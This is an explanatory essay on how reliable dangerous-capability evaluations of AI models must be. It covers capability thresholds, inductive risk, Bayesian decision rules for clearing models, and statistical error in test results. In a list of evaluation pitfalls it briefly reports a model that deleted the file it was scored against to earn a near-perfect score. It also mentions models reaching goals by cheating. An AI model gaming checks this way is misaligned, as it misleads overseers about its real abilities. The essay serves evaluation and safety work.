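# Accuracy standards for dangerous-capability evaluations: how they depend on purpose and who may set them

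## What an accuracy standard for a dangerous-capability evaluation is

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or making a pathogen. Developers of the most capable models run these tests before release, and some government institutes and nonprofits run them too. The results affect whether a model is released, who can use it and with what safeguards. An accuracy standard is the requirement, written or unwritten, for how reliable an evaluation must be, and how sure its reader must be, before anyone may base such a decision on it.

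*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Many impressive skills do not meet this definition. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment changes little for someone who has no centrifuges.

Evaluators also cannot stage the harm they worry about. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes the usual alternative, which is to measure the model on proxy tasks. Testers cannot let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps that amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. Much of the difficulty with accuracy comes from the differences between the proxy task and the real one.

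### From a threat to a decision

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) uses a cyber example to show how a test comes about. An official has to decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and worries that it could let software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The official narrows the worry to developers whom the infrastructure operators already employ, and to the coming year. These insiders can already program and don't need help scouting the target from outside, but they lack the skill of lateral movement, which means getting from a machine they already control to more important machines on the same network. The official therefore focuses on lateral movement, and sets the danger level at code that succeeds 10% of the time in moving through the network and doing damage, such as wiping a server.

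For one such evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over fully. AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. Its paper *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this model, announced by Anthropic, its developer, in April 2026, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI "cannot say for sure" how the model would fare against well-defended systems.

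Deciding what to do about such a model was up to Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the company considered the model dangerous enough to launch an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software.

### Harm, ability and certainty

People who argue about a result like this one are often arguing about different questions, one of which is how much harm to tolerate. A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable". A threshold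 for AI might say that a model must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. No test can determine what that limit should be. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. It treats the acceptable level as a normative choice that somebody outside the evaluation has to make, taking the model's benefits into account.

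A capability threshold is the level of ability at which extra safeguards or restrictions become due. The official's 10% is a capability threshold. Because estimates of risk from AI are still highly unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Connecting the two requires a model of how an ability leads to harm, and that model is open to dispute. Some of the sceptics Epoch AI describes point out that another AI model, GPT-5.5, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. They accept the scores but dispute how much harm results from the abilities measured.

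Two officials can agree on how much harm is tolerable and on the 10% threshold but still differ on the accuracy standard, which is how large a chance of being wrong they will accept. Suppose testers give a new model ten attempts and it fails them all. One official is satisfied. The other asks for 29 straight failures, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail ten times in a row in about 35% of such tests, but would fail 29 times in a row in less than 5%. A score above the threshold can also be inconclusive. A model exactly at the threshold would succeed three or more times in ten in about 7% of tests, so a score of 3 out of 10 would not quite convince someone who wanted 95% confidence that the model had passed 10%.

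Published methods tend to leave this part open. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the capability threshold at the design stage so that they don't argue about it after the results are in, but their guidance on test design excludes the number of runs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, quotes one developer as saying that no fixed set of quantitative metrics is yet possible and that it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold by "expert deliberation". The reviewers object that the developer should at least publish the tests and cut-offs it currently uses. A company that decides this way still has an accuracy standard, but outsiders cannot tell what it is.

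### The kinds of error

A false negative occurs when evaluators judge a model to be below a capability threshold that it has reached, and a false positive occurs when they judge it to have reached a threshold that it has not. According to Gekker and colleagues, missing a dangerous capability can lead to decisions with serious consequences, while too strict a test can hold back a useful model unnecessarily and erode the trust in the evaluation that will be needed when a real danger appears.

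Sensitivity is the share of models at or above the threshold that an evaluation detects, and specificity is the share of models below it that the evaluation clears. Suppose an evaluation raises the alarm if a model succeeds even once in ten attempts. Among 20 models at the threshold, each succeeding 10% of the time, it would catch about 13, a sensitivity of 65%. Among 20 much weaker models that succeed 2% of the time, it would clear about 16, a specificity of roughly 80%. With 29 attempts instead of ten, the same rule would catch about 19 of the 20 models at the threshold but clear only about 11 of the 20 weaker ones, because each extra attempt gives a weak model another chance to succeed by luck. The right balance between missed detections and false alarms depends on the consequences of each.

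Sensitivity also depends on how far a model is above the threshold. With ten attempts, the same rule would catch a model that succeeds 30% of the time in about 97% of tests. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical paper on such testing, therefore defines sensitivity separately for each level of danger. A single sensitivity figure for an evaluation means little without a description of the models it applies to.

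All of these figures cover luck and nothing else. Other errors stay however many times testers repeat the test, and Gekker and colleagues collect several:

- In one hacking exercise a model produced the hidden answer without ever touching the file that contained it, because the exercise had been in its training data.
- In a debugging task that scored the match between a model's output and a certain file, the model deleted the file, returned nothing and earned a nearly perfect score.
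- On questions that require a model to simulate a long procedure, a model that gets 90% of the way and slips at the last step scores zero, which could hide an ability that would be quite enough to help a human attacker.
- Testers who cut a model off from the internet for safety deny it something that most real attackers have.

The last of these depends partly on elicitation, the prompting, tools, computing time and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation produces false negatives. In the AISI simulation, each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. AISI expects better results with a higher limit, so the model's 3 out of 10 is best read as a minimum.

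Ruling out means showing, with stated confidence, that a model is below a capability threshold. This is hard because even a test with no successes gives only an upper limit on the true success rate. Zero successes in ten attempts rules out, at 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 26%, which is too high a limit for an official concerned about a 10% rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same statistics to tests that count harmful answers, where none in 520 prompts puts the upper limit at 0.57%, or one in 174, and none in 2,100 puts it at 0.14%.

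Even a tight limit of this sort holds only for the tasks and elicitation that the testers used. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) claims that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities, and the claim should be understood in this sense. Testers can bound a model's success rate on a given cyber range, but to conclude that "this model cannot attack a real network", they also need the premise that the range and the test conditions resemble the real case. Goemans and colleagues have developers state that premise as a separate claim with its own evidence, which at least gives critics something definite to challenge.

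A safety margin is the distance that a developer keeps between the measured result and the threshold, to allow for error and for later improvement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes margins in months or in "effective compute", a measure of the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company would instead consider a model safely below its threshold for automating AI research if the model could not yet reach a less demanding level of ability. Later tests of Mythos Preview show why some margin is needed. When AISI tested a newer version of the model, it completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 it also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. Two batches of ten could differ by three successes through luck alone, so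 the second simulation is better evidence that the model had improved.

### Forms of release and kinds of actor

What an error costs depends on how far the model travels. The main forms of release are these:

- Internal use: only the developer's own staff and systems run the model.
- Restricted access: the developer admits chosen or vetted users, who often meet fewer refusals than the public would.
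- Public access through a service: anyone may use the model on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can still monitor it, change it or switch it off.
- Open weights: the developer publishes the model's parameters for download and, as Goemans and colleagues note of open models, can no longer take it offline effectively, because others can copy and redistribute it.

Developers divide deployment and release into slightly different stages. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, for instance, lists internal, limited and controlled deployment, then closed and open release.

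Developers, regulators and independent evaluators all help shape the accuracy standard. Developers build the models, run most of the evaluations and decide on release, usually under a frontier safety framework, a published policy on what they test for and what they do when a capability appears. Regulators are public authorities that can bind developers, within the powers that legislation gives them. Independent evaluators are private or governmental bodies, such as AISI, that test models from outside the developer and generally need its cooperation. That dependence directly affects accuracy. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, all of which can lower the confidence their results deserve.

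### Why the question is live in 2026

Developers now make release decisions using results that they say cannot rule out a dangerous capability. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its safety policy in February, it said that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests alone do not make a strong case that the risk is high. Slower laboratory studies had remained ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time they finished. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as if it could, applied the matching safeguards and released it, reasoning that the exact answer matters less once the safeguards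 are in place. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. By September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company had concluded that the model does meet that level and planned to limit access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Treating a model as having reached a threshold when developers cannot rule it out is a cautious accuracy standard, but it works only while they have stronger safeguards to apply, and they must still rule out the next threshold. For Opus 5, the next threshold was the ability to stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that the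 model falls short of it, partly because it had evidence that another of its models, Mythos 5, was still stronger in that field.

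## How the costs of error set the required accuracy

The two officials who disagreed over ten failed attempts may agree about the data and differ only in how bad they think a mistake would be. Philosophers of science have long debated whether such a difference should affect how people interpret evidence. They call the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Their debate applies directly to clearing an AI model, because anyone who does so accepts the hypothesis that the model is below a capability threshold.

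Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists required before they set off the first atomic bomb, and whether anyone there had framed the question that way.

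A tester who adopts 95% confidence out of habit is still choosing to accept a particular risk of error. Rudner quotes a textbook of the time, which said that the usual significance levels (5%, 1% and 0.3%) had become established "without any rigid theoretical justification".

### Judgements made before the verdict

Rudner considered only the last step, accepting or rejecting the hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists take the same kind of risk much earlier. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxins, a class of pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals.

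The costs of error first matter in the choice of method, including the significance level. A stricter level produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. In toxicology, false positives lead to overregulation, which costs industry money, while false negatives lead to underregulation, which harms public health. Only a better or larger study reduces both kinds of error, and studies are expensive. A two-year cancer study on 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

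Experts may also disagree about what the evidence shows. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published an important study of dioxin in rats in 1978. Pathologists examined its slides of female rat livers at least three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 reading disagreed among themselves and settled the doubtful cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules afterwards. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because most of the borderline growths were in the livers of rats on the two higher doses, which showed visible signs of poisoning.

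People who score AI evaluations have to judge borderline cases. A model may write attack code that works only after a human fixes one line, or it may reach the goal by cheating, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has had to decide how to score. Counting every such run as a failure lowers the test's sensitivity, and an official who sees only the final success rate can't correct for that.

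Douglas thinks values may not replace evidence, and writes that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" remains a bad argument in science as elsewhere. In her view, values enter only through the consequences of error, so they matter little where a mistake is very unlikely or would affect nothing outside the research.

### Adequate for which decision

If the required strength of evidence depends on the consequences, nobody can call a test accurate enough without naming the decision it serves. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, develops this idea for scientific models, such as simulations of storm surges or the climate. In her account, a model is adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if using it that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. This depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on how well the model represents its target. For example, a highly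 accurate set of equations can be inadequate for explaining something to people who cannot follow them. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extend the view to data. It also applies fairly naturally to tests. An evaluation that puts little effort into eliciting a model's capabilities may be adequate for raising an alarm, because a success still shows that the model has the capability, but inadequate for clearing the model.

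Parker also distinguishes direct from indirect tests of adequacy. A forecaster can test a storm-surge model directly by comparing its predictions with many real storms. Engineers who simulate how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor want to test the simulation before an accident happens, so they check it against the spread of other materials in other places and then have to argue that the cases are alike. Dangerous-capability evaluations mostly have to be tested indirectly too. When the evidence does not support the intended purpose, Parker suggests looking for an easier one that is still of interest, as when climate modellers claim to show what could happen instead of what will. Similarly, an evaluation that cannot rule out a capability may show that the capability is a real possibility.

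In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses an example from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for a purpose can stop being a good standard for judging data when the people who generate the data are separate from those who use them. This separation is common in AI. A developer may design an evaluation to help its engineers decide on safeguards, and a government may later use the results for a purpose nobody considered when choosing the number of runs.

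Parker's "very likely" also leaves open how likely. The costs of error can supply a figure.

### The decision rule

Suppose that there are only two options, to clear a model or to restrict it. Let p be the probability that the model has reached the capability threshold. L is the cost of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and B is the cost of wrongly restricting a harmless one. On average, clearing the model then costs p × L and restricting it costs (1 − p) × B. Clearing is the cheaper option when

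p × L < (1 − p) × B,

which is the same as

p < B / (B + L).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If wrongly clearing a model is nine times as bad as the other mistake, the cut-off is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%.

This applies what Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, calls the Bayes criterion: choose the action with the greater expected value. Jeffrey points out that a choice between two actions requires only the ratios of certain differences in value, so L and B are differences too. L is the difference in value between clearing a dangerous model and restricting it. It is smaller than the whole harm of an attack if restriction would not have prevented the attack, for instance because the attacker could have used a rival's model. B is the difference that restriction makes when the model is harmless, such as lost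 revenue, delayed research and defenders who go without a useful tool. Both L and B vary between restricted access, public access and open weights, so a model can be fit for one form of release and unfit for another.

### From the cut-off to a required sensitivity

The rule concerns the probability that a model is dangerous given its test result, but evaluators usually know how often the test misses a dangerous model instead. Rudner treats these two kinds of probability as the same when he explains a 5% significance level as being wrong once in every twenty times. Suppose an evaluation misses 5% of dangerous models and clears 90% of harmless ones. If half of the tested models are dangerous, about 5% of those cleared will be dangerous too. If nine in ten are dangerous, a third of the cleared models will be. If only one in a hundred is dangerous, fewer than one in a thousand of the cleared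 models will be.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the connection. Write π for the prior probability of danger (the probability before the test), s for sensitivity and c for specificity. After a negative result, the probability that the model is dangerous is

π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)c].

To clear the model, this must be no higher than B / (B + L). Rearranging gives the largest share of dangerous models that the evaluation may miss:

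1 − s ≤ c × (B / L) × (1 − π) / π.

In an example with invented numbers, wrongly clearing a model costs 99 times as much as wrongly restricting it, so the cut-off is a 1% probability of danger. If the prior probability of danger is 20% and specificity is 90%, the evaluation may miss at most 3.6% of dangerous models (0.9 × 1/99 × 4). Its sensitivity must therefore be at least 96.4%.

For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the evaluation clears 720 of the 800 harmless ones. If at most 1% of cleared models may be dangerous, the evaluation can clear no more than seven of the 200 dangerous ones.

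An evaluation that falls short of this figure does not help the official decide. With a sensitivity of 90%, a negative result would lower the probability of danger from 20% to 2.7%, which is still above 1%. The official should therefore restrict the model whether it passes or fails, and has no reason to spend money on the test.

The required sensitivity varies a good deal with the other numbers. The table keeps specificity at 90%.

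| Prior probability of danger | L is 9 times B (cut-off 10%) | L is 99 times B (cut-off 1%) | L is 999 times B (cut-off 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no test needed to clear | 82.7% | 98.3% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 90.0% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

A tenfold rise in the cost ratio cuts the permitted share of misses to a tenth of its previous value. The prior matters nearly as much. In the middle column, a test with a sensitivity of 97% is good enough when one model in five is dangerous but not when one in two is. Because the prior tends to rise as models improve, a developer that keeps the same evaluation from one generation to the next may find that a pass no longer justifies release.

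Specificity has a smaller effect, and lowering it raises the required sensitivity. If the evaluation cleared only half of the harmless models, the required sensitivity in the example would rise from 96.4% to 98.0%. False alarms take harmless models out of the cleared group, so the dangerous models that the evaluation misses make up a larger share of it.

This matters for the rule of raising the alarm at a single success. Suppose that every dangerous model succeeds in 10% of attempts and every harmless one in 2%, with the costs and the prior as before. Evaluators would then need 38 attempts rather than 29, and more than half of the harmless models would set off the alarm by luck. With 60 attempts and an alarm at two successes, sensitivity would be 98.6% and specificity 66%, both better than under the single-success rule with 38 attempts. As with Douglas's rats, reducing both errors requires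 a bigger test.

A model far above the danger threshold could do more harm than one just over it, but the analysis so far treats danger as a yes-or-no matter. Jeffrey's version of the criterion covers any number of hypotheses, so evaluators could give each level of danger its own probability and its own estimate of how bad an error would be, though they would then have more numbers to defend.

### The burden of proof

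Officials rarely state how heavily they weigh missed dangers against false alarms. More often, they presume either that a model is dangerous until someone rules that out, or that it is safe until someone shows danger. The two presumptions can lead to opposite verdicts on the same data.

The invented evaluation has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 20%, a pass lowers that probability to 2.7% and a fail raises it to 69%. Neither result would change the decision of an official who presumes danger and clears a model only below 1%, or of one who presumes safety and restricts a model only above 95%. The first would restrict the model even if it passed, and the second would clear it even if it failed.

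Small samples have the same effect. If the threshold is a 10% success rate and a model succeeds in three or fewer of ten attempts, evaluators cannot conclude with 95% confidence that its true rate is either above or below the threshold. The verdict then depends entirely on which side has the burden of proof.

Douglas describes a 1978 study in which rats on the lowest dose of dioxin did not have significantly more tumours than rats that received none. Some toxicologists took this as a sign that there is a dose below which dioxin does not cause cancer. Others replied that 50 rats per group were too few to detect an extra cancer in one rat out of a hundred, so the lowest dose might still cause some cancers. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

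Under the decision rule, each presumption implies a judgement about how bad the two kinds of error are. Restricting a model only when danger is at least 95% probable makes sense if wrongly restricting it is 19 times as bad as wrongly clearing it. That could be true of a minor capability with many good uses, but it is hard to believe of a model that might help someone cause mass casualties. Clearing a model only when danger is less than 1% probable implies that wrongly clearing it is 99 times as bad as wrongly restricting it.

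Another argument for presuming danger is that developers have a reason to pay for a stronger test if a weak one leaves their model restricted, but not if it leaves the model free. A blanket presumption of danger would be wasteful for models that are plainly too weak to matter, but a low prior deals with that problem. In the first column of the table, a model with a 5% prior needs no test to be cleared.

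### Can evaluators leave the costs to others?

Many scientists dislike the idea that moral judgements belong in their work, and several philosophers have tried to keep such judgements out. Brown says most specialists reject value-free science, though there is no complete consensus.

Jeffrey made the most direct attempt. In his view, scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let others decide what to do. If a sample from a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus, that might be enough evidence of safety for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. A scientist who calls the batch safe or unsafe will fail one of them, but could serve both by reporting a single probability. Adopting the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is wrong for every less demanding use.

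Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other. But he conceded that his proposal presupposes a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to carry out, and does not resemble ordinary science, where textbooks list the laws of electrodynamics without giving a degree of confirmation for each.

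Much of Jeffrey's argument holds for AI evaluations. The decision rule already divides the work as he proposed, because p comes from the evidence, while L and B come from whoever is responsible for the decision. Who that should be is a separate dispute. The same results may also have to inform decisions about an internal trial, a restricted release and a public release, just as the doctor and the vet had to use the same batch of vaccine. Reporting only "below threshold" cannot give all three decisions the information they need.

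Jeffrey's proposal leaves out the work that comes before the report. Someone has to choose the number of runs in advance, and a probability of 2.7% is little help to an official whose cut-off is 1%. Someone also has to decide how to score the borderline runs. *Making Uncertainties Explicit*, a more recent chapter on Jeffrey's ideal, sensibly defends it only where the choice of method adds little uncertainty and where neither scientists nor decision-makers are likely to manipulate or misunderstand the figures. The chapter argues that climate science does not meet those conditions. Evaluations don't look like a better candidate when their results shift with elicitation and the evaluators may have a commercial interest in the answer.

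Evaluators also don't generally produce the probabilities that Jeffrey wanted them to hand over. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, most of them for known problems such as toxic output or prompts that get round a model's refusals. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only measure was the proportion of passes or fails. Developers of such benchmarks sometimes present this proportion as the probability of unsafe behaviour, typically without a confidence interval or any allowance for conditions outside the test. But a model that fails 3% of a fixed set of prompts does not necessarily have a 3% probability of doing harm, or of being dangerous.

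Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that scientists can avoid value-laden decisions by making their uncertainties explicit and wording their findings carefully, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. They don't have to assign a probability to the finding. An evaluator could write, "if attackers get no more out of this model than we did, it will succeed less than 10% of the time on networks like this one". Someone who doesn't believe the rate would stay below 10% for real attackers could still accept that sentence.

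Betz's critics doubt that careful wording gets rid of the judgement. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that inquiry involves unavoidable trade-offs. Hedging is an example, because each condition a scientist attaches to a claim makes it less likely to be wrong but also less informative. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a direct reply to Betz, argues that even the IPCC cannot avoid translating its claims for its readers. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, reaches a similar conclusion about anyone who advises policy-makers, for what she calls deep-seated pragmatic reasons. The evaluator's sentence above depends on whether real attackers will get more out of the model. If the evaluator knows more about that than the official does, leaving it as an "if" passes the hardest part of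 the question to the person less able to answer it. The hedge is still useful because it shows the official what else to ask.

The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished accepting a hypothesis from acting on it, and Audi examines Rudner's argument in light of that distinction. Douglas notes that Levi allowed only values internal to inquiry to influence acceptance. On this view, a scientist could believe that a model is probably harmless while advising everyone to treat it as dangerous. Anthropic did something like this when it applied the stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 5 without claiming to know that the model needed them. The distinction is useful for honest reporting, but it doesn't change the decision rule, which covers only when to clear a model. It helps less where a safety framework automatically requires safeguards once a model is found to have reached a threshold, because making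 that finding is then, in effect, taking the action.

### When nobody knows the costs

The practical objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody has a good estimate of how much harm would result from releasing a model that can help make a pathogen, or how much benefit would be lost by withholding one that cannot. Published benchmarks provide little basis for such estimates. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for the grades.

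However, the rule requires less information than the objection assumes. It needs only the ratio of L to B, and often a rough range will do. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend stating probabilities as intervals when knowledge is poor, together with a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. (In the studies of hiring tools that they reviewed, 75% of results had no estimate of variability.) Suppose people can agree only that the prior is between 10% and 40% and that L is between 50 and 200 times B. With specificity at 90%, the required sensitivity is between 83.8% and 99.3%. This range is wide, but it settles some cases. People who accept it should not clear a model on a test with 80% sensitivity, but they can rely on a pass from a test with 99.5%. They could still disagree about a test with 95% sensitivity, but they would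 know that they were disagreeing about the prior or the ratio of L to B.

If even the prior is unknown, an older criterion called minimax can be used. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed it, and it selects the procedure whose worst outcome is least bad. The loss from restricting every model is at most B, which occurs when the model is harmless. The average loss from following the test can reach (1 − s) × L when the model is dangerous. With L at 99 times B, following the test has the better worst case only if its sensitivity is above 99.0%, whatever the prior. In the invented example, the Bayes calculation gives the same threshold at a prior of about 47%. Jeffrey considered minimax far too pessimistic as a general policy, since it treats nature as an opponent that wants to harm us. He granted that extreme caution is sometimes warranted but knew of no account of when. The pessimism is somewhat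 easier to defend for some dangerous capabilities, where the opponent is a person who does want to do harm and will look for the model that the test missed.

An official who declines to estimate the costs still makes a judgement about them. Clearing a model at a 5% probability of danger means acting as if L were at most 19 times B, even if nobody wrote that down. Rudner complained that scientists who make such decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly" leave an essential part of their method out of control. If the official writes down the ratio of L to B, even a crude one, critics can challenge it.

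The approach breaks down when people cannot agree on any upper limit for L, as may happen with an engineered pandemic. As L grows, the required sensitivity approaches 100%, which no evaluation can reach. Under the rule, the official must then restrict every model whose prior is not practically zero. Further testing will not change this result, but a safeguard can if it lowers L by making a dangerous model less harmful once people have access to it.

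## How accurate the evaluations can be shown to be

In the invented example, an official could rely on a pass only if the evaluation's sensitivity was at least 96.4%. Real evaluations don't come with a sensitivity figure. Evaluators have a record of passes and failures on a set of tasks, and they have to judge how far that record might differ from what the model would do for an attacker. Statisticians know how to measure the part of the difference that is due to chance, but the rest is harder to measure.

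### Sampling error

Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible tasks, so the 30% is an estimate of the model's pass rate on the whole set. The typical size of the chance error, called the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the observed pass rate and n is the number of tasks. Here it comes to 4.6 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 21% to 39%. If testers drew new sets of tasks again and again and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many tasks.

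The formula is an approximation that works well only for large tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small ones. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. When a model fails every task, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width, as if the testers were certain. This is a serious defect for dangerous-capability evaluations, which often have few tasks and would clear a model that failed them all. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives that are just as easy to compute, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian calculation. They consider an older "exact" method too cautious because its intervals are wider than necessary, though for ruling out a capability, an interval that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow.

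When a model fails every attempt, testers can use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on its success rate. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit, which is very close to 3/n. The limit is about 5% after 60 straight failures and about 1% after 300. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so testers need about 460 straight failures to reach a limit of 1%.

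Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial had, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the general formula for small early trials, since researchers may want a confidence level other than 95%. Before using either, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thorough the methods for detecting the side effect were. If 300 patients took a drug and nobody tested their blood, the absence of reported liver damage is weak evidence that the drug is safe for the liver. Likewise, 300 failures by a model are weak evidence that it lacks a capability if the testers prompted it badly.

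Many developers of AI tests don't even calculate chance error. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Why related tasks count for less

The formulas above assume that tasks are independent. But tasks often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get all of them wrong. Miller found that allowing for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The test is therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

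Statisticians estimate the loss by dividing the number of tasks by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tasks in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ at 0.74 for a set of school mathematics problems in which each template generates many variants. On that estimate, 100 problems made from ten templates carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. Qiu then checked how much scores varied from one draw of problems to the next. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Intervals that ignored the grouping were no wider in the second case, and only 51% of them contained the true score.

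Other groupings matter less. Programming tasks from the same code repository have little in common beyond their difficulty, and Qiu found that 40 tasks from two repositories were about as informative as 26 drawn at random.

The correction can change the verdict of a dangerous-capability evaluation. Suppose a model fails all 300 cyber tasks, but the testers made the tasks by writing ten variations of each of 30 basic exercises, and ρ is 0.5. The 300 failures then count as roughly 55 independent failures, and the upper limit on the success rate rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

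Repeating the same tasks can remove only part of the uncertainty in a score. Miller gives an example in which the questions are spread evenly in difficulty, from trivial to impossible for the model. Attempting each question six times instead of once reduces the variance of the score (the square of the standard error) by five-ninths, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. Similarly, AISI's ten runs of Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network provided evidence about the model's success rate on that network, but even a thousand more runs would not have shown how much the rate varies between networks.

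If a test has only one or two groups of tasks, evaluators can't use it alone to estimate how much precision the grouping loses. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from a single repository and tried to estimate the uncertainty by resampling repositories, none of the intervals contained the true score. But public results from ten earlier systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical new system to within about 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. A developer that keeps detailed results from its older models could do the same with its private tests.

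### A laboratory trial with novices

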